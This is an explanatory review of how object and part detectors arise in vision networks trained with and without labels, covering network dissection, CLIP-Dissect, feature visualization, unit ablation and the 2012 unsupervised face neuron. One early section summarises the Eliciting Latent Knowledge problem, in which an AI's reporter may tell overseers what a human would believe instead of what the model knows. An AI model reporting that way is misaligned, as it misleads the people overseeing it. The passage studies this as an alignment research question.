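# Object and part detectors in vision networks trained with and without human labels

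## What an object or part detector is and how one is found

An image-recognition network passes the pixels of a picture through layers of simple calculations to produce an output, often the name of the thing in the picture. Each layer is made of many small components. Researchers who examine these components one at a time find that many respond to things people have words for. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) show one that responds to table lamps. Its network had learned to sort photographs by type of place, using labels such as "kitchen" or "living room", and no one had marked the lamps in those photographs. Researchers call such a component an object detector, or a part detector if it responds to part of an object, such as a wheel or a dog's head.

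These detectors may come from human labels, which bring human categories into the network. A lamp detector, for example, may be a by-product of learning what a living room is. The images alone could also be enough, since lamps, wheels and faces recur in photographs whether or not anyone labels them. Comparing networks trained with and without labels could help distinguish these explanations, provided there is a way to find and count the detectors.

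### Units, layers and training

The convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of numbers (weights), a few pixels wide, that gives a high value wherever the image beneath it matches the filter's pattern. The values from one filter form a map of where the pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps, so deeper filters cover more of the image and can respond to more complicated patterns. Each map is a channel of its layer and counts as one unit. AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012 used in much of the early work, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, and each gives a map of 13 by 13 values.

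A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's list with information from every other patch, and a small network then processes each patch separately. A unit is one neuron in a layer. It has one value per patch, so its values also form a map, 14 by 14 for an image 224 pixels wide. This map is harder to interpret than a convolutional unit's, because a transformer neuron's value at one patch may depend on something in the opposite corner of the image, while a convolutional unit's value depends on the region around its position.

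Both designs start with random weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds in images, compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. In supervised training the target is a label, a category name that a person gave the image. Two labelled collections are very common in this literature. ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 object categories, and the Places365 version of Places has 1.6 million images in 365 scene categories. In self-supervised training the target comes from the image itself. The network may have to restore the colour in a grey photograph, fill in hidden patches, or match two altered copies of one picture. Neither kind of training sets a target for any single unit in the middle of the network, so what a unit comes to respond to is a side effect.

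### Why it matters where the parts come from

Part of the interest is practical. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and under some plans the camera still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. A model that predicts this footage correctly must contain the fact of the theft in some form, and the problem is to train a second component, a reporter, to state it. They hope for a "direct translator", which converts the model's internal variables into terms a person uses. But training may instead produce the "human simulator" they fear, which answers with what a person watching the footage would believe, because the two behave identically on easy cases.

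The translation gets harder as the model's concepts get further from ours, a gap Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. In one of their examples, a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, while the model has a variable for every point in space, and a short loop over the points connects the two. Adding levels in between, from solid objects down to molecules, atoms and fields, makes the translation longer, with no obvious limit. Past some length, the simulator is simpler than the translation, and a preference for simple reporters stops helping.

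The argument is about hypothetical predictors, so applying it to units in vision networks is an inference. A network whose units already stand for wheels, heads and windows should need a shorter translation, and people should find its knowledge easier to read. If units match human concepts only because people supplied the labels, there is little reason to expect the same match in systems that learn from raw video or sensor data.

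Some researchers expect a match even without labels. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2020, holds that the structure of the world makes some concepts natural ones to learn. On this view, most details of a thing don't affect anything far away from it, but a small summary of them does, so very different kinds of learners should settle on the same summaries. Wentworth's case is mostly theoretical, and readers again have to work out what it implies for a unit in a vision network.

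In the essay *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, propose that analogous features, and analogous circuits connecting them, form across models and tasks. They call this universality. By a feature they mean a single unit, or a weighted combination of units, that responds to something definite. They call the claim speculative and their evidence "anecdotal". The evidence is two kinds of simple unit that they kept finding in AlexNet, VGG19, versions of Inception and residual networks, and in models trained on Places as well as on ImageNet. One kind responds to curves, and the other responds where fine detail on one side meets a blurred area on the other. Neither kind detects objects or parts, and the networks are all classifiers trained with labels, so the essay doesn't test its hypothesis on object or part detectors, or on networks trained without labels.

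### Network dissection

A test needs a way to decide what a unit detects without relying on someone's impression of a few pictures. The most widely used method is network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in the paper that shows the lamp unit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version by largely the same team, includes more tests and discusses the method's limits more frankly. Network dissection treats a unit's map as a possible outline of some concept in the image and scores how well it fits.

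That takes images in which people have already outlined the concepts. The team assembled them from five existing collections and called the result Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". It has six types of concept:

| Type | Concepts | Average images per concept | How the concept is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Pixel by pixel |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Pixel by pixel |
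| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Pixel by pixel |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Pixel by pixel, by an automatic method |

Zhou and colleagues count 1,197 concepts in total, fewer than the sum of the rows, presumably because some words belong to more than one type. They merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

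The network processes every image in Broden without further training, and the program records each unit's map for each image. For each unit, the program pools the values from all positions in all images and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. Each unit gets its own threshold, so a unit with generally large values gains no advantage. The program then enlarges each map to the resolution of the annotations by interpolation and keeps the areas at or above the threshold, which are where the unit responds most strongly.

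The program compares those patches with the annotated area of every concept. The score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here Mₖ(x) is the area that unit k highlights in image x, L_c(x) is the area that annotators marked as concept c, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The sums include only images with at least one annotation of the same type as c. For example, if no one outlined any parts in an image, we can't use it to tell whether a unit hits or misses a part. The score ranges from 0, when the areas never overlap, to 1, when they are identical.

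A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is named after the one with the highest IoU. Zhou and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors in each network but leave the order of the networks stable.

A layer can be summarised by its total detectors, the number of units that match some concept, and its unique detectors, the number of different concepts they match. If ten units match "dog" and one matches "lamp", the layer has eleven total detectors and two unique ones. The team prefers the unique count as a measure of variety, but concedes that it may favour large networks. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768, many more unique detectors appeared, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's. A fair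 comparison between training with and without labels therefore requires two networks of the same design and width.

### A worked example, and a ceiling

Suppose the relevant images contain 10 million pixels and a unit highlights 0.5% of them, or 50,000 pixels. Annotators have marked 60,000 pixels as lamp, and 20,000 of these lie inside the highlighted area. The union is 50,000 + 60,000 − 20,000 = 90,000 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 20,000 / 90,000, or about 0.22. If paintings cover 40,000 pixels and the unit overlaps them by 3,000, the union is 87,000 pixels and the IoU is about 0.034. The unit is a lamp detector because its IoU for lamps is above the cutoff, while its IoU for paintings is below it.

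An IoU of 0.22 is close to the top of the range in practice. The project page for *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, shows thirty chosen units from three networks trained on Places365. These units detect houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293. The scores are low because a unit's map is coarse and its patches rarely follow an object's edge.

The cutoff is much looser than these examples suggest. In the lamp case, an overlap of about 4,230 pixels would be enough to reach 0.04, so the unit would pass with less than 9% of its highlighted area on lamps. That is still about fourteen times what chance would give, since lamps cover only 0.6% of the pixels. But such a unit would not respond mostly to lamps, and a detector count alone doesn't distinguish it from one that does.

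The 0.5% rule also limits how high a unit can score. If a unit's highlighted area lies entirely on sky, the intersection is the whole highlighted area and the union is all of the sky, so the IoU equals 0.005 divided by the share of Broden's pixels that are sky. If sky filled a third of the picture in a quarter of the images, its share would be about 8%, and this perfect sky unit would score 0.06, far below the rough lamp detector in the example. No unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, because even a perfect one would score below 0.04.

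Colours come close to this limit. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average, and a perfect detector for an average colour scores about 0.055. The highest possible score depends on a concept's share of the pixels in the whole collection, so an object that fills the frame in only a few dozen photographs is not affected.

Zhou and colleagues chose this tight threshold because looser ones led to more units being labelled as colours, textures and large regions. For example, one unit that responds most strongly to paintings and another that responds most strongly to horses were both labelled "brown" at a loose threshold. Thresholds tighter than 0.5% missed objects. The 0.5% setting suits things of moderate size, but it makes dissection poor at identifying detectors for walls, skies and floors.

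### Do people agree with the names?

Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the names given to units in an AlexNet. The network was trained on Places205, an earlier version of the Places collection with 205 categories. Raters saw fifteen images with highlights on the patches that activated a unit most strongly, and answered whether a word or phrase described most of those patches. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had looked at the same units in an earlier study. The raters did not know the source of each phrase.

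In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of dissection's names and 91% of the human phrases. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute dissection's weak first-layer result to Broden, whose colours and textures match only a minority of what the early units respond to. For object units in the last layer, raters accepted 75% of dissection's names and 90% of the human ones. For texture units, the figures were 39% and 96%. Dissection did slightly better than humans on scene units, with 86% against 81%, but there were only 21 of these.

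Some disagreements between people and the program are about which description to pick. For one unit, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the program chose "crosswalk". Another unit, which raters took for a windows detector, matched the texture "chequered".

These percentages cover only the 194 of 256 last-layer units that people could already describe. For those units, dissection usually finds an acceptable name. The percentages don't measure how often it names a unit that people would call meaningless, which is the error that matters most when the counts are low.

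### Feature visualization and CLIP-Dissect

Feature visualization works without annotated images. It starts from random noise and computes how changing each pixel would affect a chosen unit's response. It then adjusts the pixels slightly to strengthen that response and repeats, usually with a constraint that keeps the result from turning into static. After many steps, the image shows what makes the unit respond strongly. Olah and colleagues value the method because it establishes a causal link, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the unit's response. Photographs that activate a unit cannot establish this link, because a unit that seems to respond to dogs may be responding to the grass in the same photographs.

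Researchers can study a unit using both feature visualization, which optimizes an image to excite the unit, and photographs that excite it. For one unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the optimized image shows a dog's head in an impossible arrangement, and the photographs show dogs' heads from many angles. Optimized images for another unit in the same network show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny front of a car. Olah and colleagues call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. Feature visualization produces a picture but no score, so a person has to interpret the picture. Researchers have since disputed how reliably these pictures represent a unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

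CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2022, names units automatically and needs no pixel annotations. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions and can therefore score how well any word fits any image. The user supplies a set of unannotated images and a list of words, such as several thousand common English ones. CLIP scores every word against every image, and a word's scores across the images form its profile. The network under study processes the same images, and the program reduces each unit's map to one number per image, which gives the unit a profile too. The program then names each unit with the word whose profile is most similar to the unit's.

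CLIP-Dissect doesn't need objects outlined by hand, but without outlines it can't check where in an image a unit responds. A unit that responds to cars and a unit that responds to the road under them have nearly the same pattern of responses across whole images, so CLIP-Dissect may give both the same name. Network dissection would show that one highlights the road rather than the car. CLIP-Dissect also always finds a closest word, however poor the fit, so it needs its own cutoff. Its names come from CLIP, which learned from human language. This doesn't undermine a comparison between networks trained with and without labels, since CLIP only describes the units and has no part in training them, but any blind spots in CLIP carry over into the names.

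### What a rotation does to the count

As described so far, these methods all examine one unit at a time. In 2017, researchers had not settled whether single units were the right thing to examine. An earlier study had reported that individual high-level units were no more interpretable than random mixtures of units. If so, naming a unit would reveal little about the network.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in the AlexNet trained on Places205, replacing them with 256 new units that were each a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the opposite rotation restores the original values exactly. For example, suppose unit A responds to lamps and unit B to dogs, and the new units are U = (A + B)/√2 and V = (B − A)/√2. U responds to both lamps and dogs and outlines neither well. But (U − V)/√2 equals A, so any later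 layer can recover A.

After the rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations removed fewer. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both, more steeply in the Places365 network, which started with more. Training had evidently aligned many concepts with single units, and random mixtures of units were much worse detectors, contrary to the earlier report.

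They also checked that the rotated layer was still usable. In the AlexNet trained on Places365, they froze the convolutional layers and retrained the top layers from scratch, once on the original values and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, and rose to 51.9% without rotation and 51.7% with it. Rotation therefore barely reduced the network's accuracy at recognising scenes, even though the method found far fewer detectors after it.

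If a network trained without labels shows few lamp detectors, it may contain no information about lamps, or it may hold that information in mixtures of units, which dissection does not detect. Information can become mixed across units even when no one rotates a layer on purpose. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the values in each layer to speed up training, sharply reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy on Places205 was 50.5%, against about 50.0% without it. The team suspects that batch normalization lets a network rotate its units freely during training. Finding concepts that lie across several units requires tools that search for combinations, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values in terms of a large learned dictionary.

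A low count of detectors can also reflect a limited vocabulary. Network dissection can only label a unit with one of Broden's 1,197 concepts. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit might detect the corner of a room, which Broden lacks, or something so specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, that its overlap with "chair" is too small to count. A longer list of words, as in CLIP-Dissect, raises this limit but doesn't remove it. With feature visualization, the vocabulary is that of the person looking at the picture. Olah and colleagues were at first baffled by units that respond to detail on one side and blur on the other. After study, they understood these units as one way of finding the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Broden has no such concept, and they had to invent the name "high-low frequency detectors". Units of this kind may well be more common in networks trained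 without labels, which have had no human categories to follow. If so, a count of nameable units would understate how much structure those networks have.

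## Classifiers trained on labelled places and objects

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) that object detectors can form in a network even when its training labels name only places. They trained an AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs from Places205, which have labels such as "office" and "street", and compared it with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, whose labels name the main object in each picture.

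Raters on Mechanical Turk interpreted the units, since network dissection did not exist yet. For each unit, they looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, with the responsible region picked out. They described the theme the images shared, marked the images that didn't fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six types, from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. About 60% of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

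In the last convolutional layer of the Places network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each lamp unit preferred a different type of lamp. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the other 115 may respond to textures or parts, or may reflect incomplete learning.

A unit this deep could in principle respond to anything in a square 195 pixels wide, which is most of the image. To find the area that affects a unit in practice, the team placed a small random patch at about 5,000 positions in each image, one at a time, and recorded where the unit's response changed. That area was only about 72 pixels wide, so a unit can respond to a lamp without responding to the whole room.

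The network also relied on objects for its answers. The team took photographs with outlined objects and removed one region at a time, always the one whose loss least reduced the network's score for the correct answer, until the network misclassified the picture. At the end, the bed remained in 87% of bedroom pictures, while a wall remained in only 28%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstore pictures, and paintings in 81% of art gallery pictures.

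Some objects have many units that detect them and others have none. The team used 8,220 fully outlined photographs of the same 205 kinds of place to test whether units come to detect the objects that are most common in the pictures or those that best help tell the labels apart. The number of units detecting an object correlated at 0.54 with the object's frequency and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative clue. This favours the labels as the explanation, since different labels for the same photographs, such as the season, would presumably make different objects useful. But the two measures overlap, and a correlation across object types can't show what would happen if the labels changed.

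### Switching units off

A unit that responds to trees may not help a network recognise forests. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by removing units from VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to classify photographs into the 365 scene categories of Places365. Before any units were removed, the network classified 53.3% of held-out photographs correctly.

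They first dissected it using the 2017 method with two changes. A segmentation network outlined objects automatically, replacing Broden's hand-drawn outlines, and each unit's highlighted area was the top 1% of its values instead of the top 0.5%. The counts are therefore not comparable with those from 2017. The automatic outlines are also imperfect, since the segmentation network's average IoU on objects is only 23.4%.

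The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts. Whole objects thus appear mostly at the end of the network, and the number of parts peaks slightly earlier. The part counts need some caution because Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right half of every object to the list of parts. These halves make up most of the 1,452 parts the method can detect, so a "part detector" may respond to the left side of a sofa rather than to a named part.

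Unit 150 detects airplanes. The training labels include airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway, but not airplane, and photographs in those categories don't always contain one. The unit's IoU with airplanes was 0.09. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which has two airplane categories and shares no images with Places. A simple cutoff on the unit's strongest response separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

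To remove a unit, the team forced its output to zero and left the rest of the network as it was, with no retraining. They measured the damage separately for each scene category, as the accuracy of telling that category from all the others, again with 50% as chance. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal did most harm detect snow, mountains, houses and trees:

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
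|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other categories. Removing the 20 most important units for a category reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on held-out ones, so the result doesn't come from picking units that happened to matter for the test images.

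Fewer than 4% of the layer's units therefore carry most of the information about any one category. Units that ranked among the four most important for many categories also tended to match a concept more closely. This fits the idea that categories share detectors, so that a tree detector helps to recognise forests, parks and ski resorts. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found a similar specialisation by removing units one at a time. A unit's selectivity, meaning how strongly it favours some classes over others, predicted the effect of its removal on individual classes well but on overall accuracy poorly.

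Bau and colleagues made the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The change weakened the responses of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those of units for beds, sofas and people's heads where there were none. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units whose responses changed most were those important to the original category or the false one.

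The team then examined a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns without labels to produce images that resemble its training photographs. This one was trained on 2.21 million pictures of kitchens. In one of its middle layers, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts. In a similar network trained on pictures of churches, removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the area of trees in the generated pictures by 53.3% and left the buildings intact.

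So object units can form without any label to predict. But units in a generator help draw an oven rather than detect one, because the image doesn't exist until the network has finished. People had also sorted the photographs beforehand, so each set contained only kitchens or only churches.

### Places against ImageNet

The number of detectors changes when both the labels and the photographs switch from scenes to objects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides for a talk by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, has the clearest figures, which count object detectors at the usual IoU cutoff of 0.04. The table's last column is the total divided by the unique count.

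| Network | Training set | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Unique object detectors | Units per detected object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places365 | 256 | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-152 | Places365 | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |

Bau and colleagues give the same figures, 81 and 40, for AlexNet with 365 scene categories in their slides on the original dissection paper. The ResNet figures are consistent with the longer paper, in which Zhou and colleagues report fewer unique object detectors in the ImageNet version than in the Places version.

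AlexNet has about 65% more object detectors when trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, than when trained on ImageNet, and they cover almost twice as many kinds of object. The difference is smaller in ResNet-152, a much deeper network, where the Places version detects 84 kinds of object and the ImageNet version 75, though the ImageNet version has more detectors in total. Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of Places to scenes being made up of several objects. A photograph of a kitchen contains a stove, a sink and cabinets, each of which helps to identify the room, whereas an ImageNet picture mostly shows one object.

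Part of the gap may come from the use of Broden to measure it. Many of Broden's outlined objects come from photographs of scenes, which favours a network trained on scenes. Broden also has a single concept "dog", while ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds. If ten units each respond to a different breed, they add ten to the total but only one to the unique count. But the raters in 2014 could write any description, and they too found more object units in the Places network. They also found more part units in the ImageNet network, with the most around its fourth convolutional layer, which makes sense if a network has to tell similar animals apart by their ears, muzzles and legs.

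Training on captions instead of category names can also produce object detectors. When Zhou and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch to caption photographs, many formed in its last convolutional layer.

### Counts that change while the labels stay the same

In the table, network design also has a large effect on the number of detectors. With ImageNet labels, AlexNet has 21 unique object detectors and ResNet-152 has 75. With Places labels, AlexNet has 40 and ResNet has 84. Across all types of concept, Zhou and colleagues rank the designs ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, from most unique detectors to fewest. Dividing the count by the number of units in the layer changes the order and puts VGG first.

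ResNet leads partly because its last layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's. But widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer beyond 768 units, to 1,024 or 2,048, added few unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts may help with recognising scenes.

Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. An AlexNet trained on Places205 without dropout formed more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, although its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 49.2% against 50.0%. Batch normalization also reduces the number of detectors. Three more runs from different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors, so chance variation in the starting weights doesn't explain these differences. A comparison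 of training with and without labels can therefore be misleading if the two networks also differ in batch normalization or dropout.

The detectors also change during training. In the AlexNet trained on Places205 for 300,000 steps of 256 images each, object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 steps. MIT CSAIL's unit-by-unit list from early in training, *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, has ten units for grass and nine for sky. A list from the middle of training, *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, covers more than twice as many concepts with only 14 more units. A later list, *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, has five grass units and no sky units above the cutoff. Of its 99 detectors, 51 match objects, 36 match textures and 4 match parts.

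The number of detectors barely rose during training, while the variety of concepts they detected more than doubled. Units 74 and 108 first responded to roads and later to cars and airplanes, which often appear on roads and runways. Unit 138 was more stable and already detected snowy mountains after 2,446 steps.

### Dog units, and what becomes of them

In the 2014 study, the objects that units in the ImageNet network detected tended to follow ImageNet's categories, which include many animals. Of the 256 units in the network's last layer, 15 detected dogs, and several more detected parts of dogs such as bodies and legs.

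In their 2017 paper, Zhou and colleagues took networks that already had detectors and continued training them on different labels, a procedure known as fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to classify Places365, and did the same in the opposite direction. After the switch from ImageNet to Places365, one unit that had detected dogs detected horses and another detected cows, animals common in scene categories such as "pasture" and "corral". A third unit, which had detected white dogs, became a waterfall detector. In the opposite direction, several units became dog detectors.

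These changes were not arbitrary. The white-dog unit responded most to the concepts "white" and "crystalline" before it settled on waterfalls, so it seems to have kept its preference for pale, textured patches while the object changed. Of the 256 units, 139 kept their concept when ImageNet gave way to Places, and 135 kept theirs in the other direction. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 that changed in the first case by what the old and new concepts had in common:

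| What the old and new concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Fine-tuning thus mostly reuses what a unit already responds to and connects it to something that matters for the new task. The experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the photographs, however, because both changed at once. About one in eight ImageNet categories is a dog breed, so dogs also appear in a large share of its photographs, and a network might form many dog units from those photographs without any labels. Measuring how much of the effect is due to the labels requires networks trained on the same photographs with different labels, or with none.

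### How an ImageNet network builds a car

Counts show which detectors a network has but not how it forms them. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, forms its detectors by examining the weights that connect one layer's units to the next. They call such a group of connected units a circuit.

Their best-supported case is the curve detectors in an early layer. Each responds to curves of one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together they cover all orientations. A curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve and line units whose positions and angles match its curve, and negative weights from those at conflicting angles. Several methods support this account. The team found that photographs and artificially drawn curves both activate these units. When they rotated a picture, the response passed from one curve unit to the next. They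 also set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the learned ones.

In deeper layers, the network handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways. Units in each pathway excite later units for the same direction and inhibit those for the opposite one. A later layer adds the two pathways together, producing a unit that responds to dog heads facing either way.

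The car detector shows most directly how a network combines part detectors into an object detector. It takes input from units in the previous layer that respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights for windows are positive at the top of the area it covers and negative at the bottom, and its weights for wheels are the reverse. The unit therefore responds to windows above wheels, although ImageNet labels don't mark where either part is.

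In the next layer, the network spreads the car information over several units that mostly detect dogs, instead of passing it to another dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units, because cars and dogs rarely appear together and later layers can tell them apart from the overall pattern. Dissection would probably label such a unit a dog detector and miss its role in recognising cars.

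*Do Semantic Parts Emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) tested whether parts generally get their own units, using photographs in which people had marked the parts of animals and vehicles. One unit in an object classifier detects bicycle wheels. But in an AlexNet adapted for finding objects, only 34 of the 123 parts tested had a convincing detector, by a fairly lenient standard. People also judged units directly, in case some responded to parts that nobody had marked, and only a small share of units did so consistently. A network trained to name objects therefore learns some of the parts that people name and many patterns that they don't. InceptionV1 does have wheel and window units, but they aren't evidence that every car part has its own unit.

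### Can optimized images be trusted?

Much of the evidence from InceptionV1 depends on feature visualization. The optimized images it produces may be unlike the inputs the network receives in practice, and two lines of work have cast doubt on how much can be learned from them.

Judy Borowski and colleagues (2020) tested whether images optimized to activate a unit help people predict what the unit does. Participants studied either optimized images or photographs that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Optimized images are therefore informative, but photographs work better for this purpose and are easier to find.

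In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic problem by modifying networks so that a unit behaved normally on photographs while feature visualization produced an unrelated picture of their choosing. They added a small circuit that distinguishes optimized images from natural ones and switches the unit's behaviour accordingly. Nobody claims that ordinary training builds such circuits, but they also found that in an ordinary classifier, optimized images and photographs of the same class produce quite different activity through most of the layers. They proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, knowing which image excites a unit most does not guarantee anything about its response to other images.

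Later work improved the images but did not remove that limit. Thomas Fel and colleagues (2023) developed MACO, which keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the level typical of photographs and optimizes only how the frequencies line up. The resulting images stay closer to natural pictures, and the method works on larger networks. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) ran prediction tests like Borowski's on nine vision models and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet and some recent ones harder.

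The objection affects some findings more than others. The curve detectors are the safest, because photographs, drawn curves and hand-written weights all support them. The names given to deeper units, such as dog heads and car windows, depend more on optimized images, though photographs support them too. The weights can be read as combining car parts into a car only if those names are right. The counts for Places and ImageNet don't use optimized images, but their vocabulary is limited and their cutoff is lenient.

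## The first networks trained without labels, 2012 and 2017

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) at Stanford and Google tested whether a network can form a face detector from unlabelled pictures. They presented the work at a conference in 2012. Some neuroscientists had conjectured that the brain has "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one category or even to one person. If a network could form such a neuron from unlabelled pictures, a baby could in principle learn to group faces just by seeing many of them.

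The training images were 200-by-200-pixel frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. To estimate how common faces were, the team ran a standard face-finding program on 100,000 small patches from these frames. It found faces in fewer than 3% of the patches.

### How the 2012 network learned

The network has three identical stages of three layers each. In the first layer of a stage, each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small square of the input, 18 pixels wide in the first stage. In the second layer, each neuron takes the square root of the sum of the squares of a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of these outputs, which makes it less sensitive to small shifts in the input. The third layer evens out contrast by subtracting the average of the neighbouring values and dividing by their overall strength.

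Unlike a convolutional network, the model doesn't share weights between neurons at different positions. This gave it a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. It also makes each unit a single neuron. A neuron at the top gives one number for a whole test picture rather than a map, so the team couldn't check where in the picture it responds.

Each stage adjusts its weights to minimize

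Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) )

xᵢ is the stage's input for image i, W₁ holds the filters, and W₂ holds the weights used to reconstruct the input from the filters' outputs. Hⱼ is fixed and determines which filters pooling neuron j combines, ε is a constant, and λ, set to 0.1, balances the two terms. The first term is the reconstruction error, and penalising it keeps the filters from discarding information. The second is the total activity of the pooling neurons, and penalising it favours descriptions in which few of them are active.

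The square root also affects which filters end up in the same pool. Suppose two filters each give an output of 1 for an image. Ignoring ε, their combined penalty is √2, or about 1.4, if they share a pool, and 2 if they are in separate pools. Training therefore tends to put filters that respond together into the same pool, and these are often variants of one pattern. The team trained all three stages together on the sum of their objectives, none of which refers to faces or any other category.

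### Choosing one neuron out of many

The team used labels only after training, when they looked for a face neuron. They assembled 37,000 test pictures, made up of 13,026 faces from a public collection and random ImageNet pictures. For every neuron, they tried 20 cutoffs between its lowest and highest response and recorded how accurately the best cutoff separated faces from other pictures. They reported the best neuron. They repeated the procedure for human bodies and cat faces, which are also common on YouTube.

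| Method | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training, with random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer after training | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as templates | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron in the trained network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

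The face neuron's 81.7% is the best result among many neurons, selected using the same test pictures. Pure luck accounts for little of it. With 37,000 pictures, a useless neuron's accuracy would stray from 64.8% by a fraction of a point, and even the luckiest of many thousands would gain only about one point. Selection has a larger effect because some of the many arbitrary patterns will resemble a face. In the template row, the team compared 100,000 random patches from the training images directly with the test pictures, and the best patch reached 74.0% with no learning. Some of those patches presumably contained faces.

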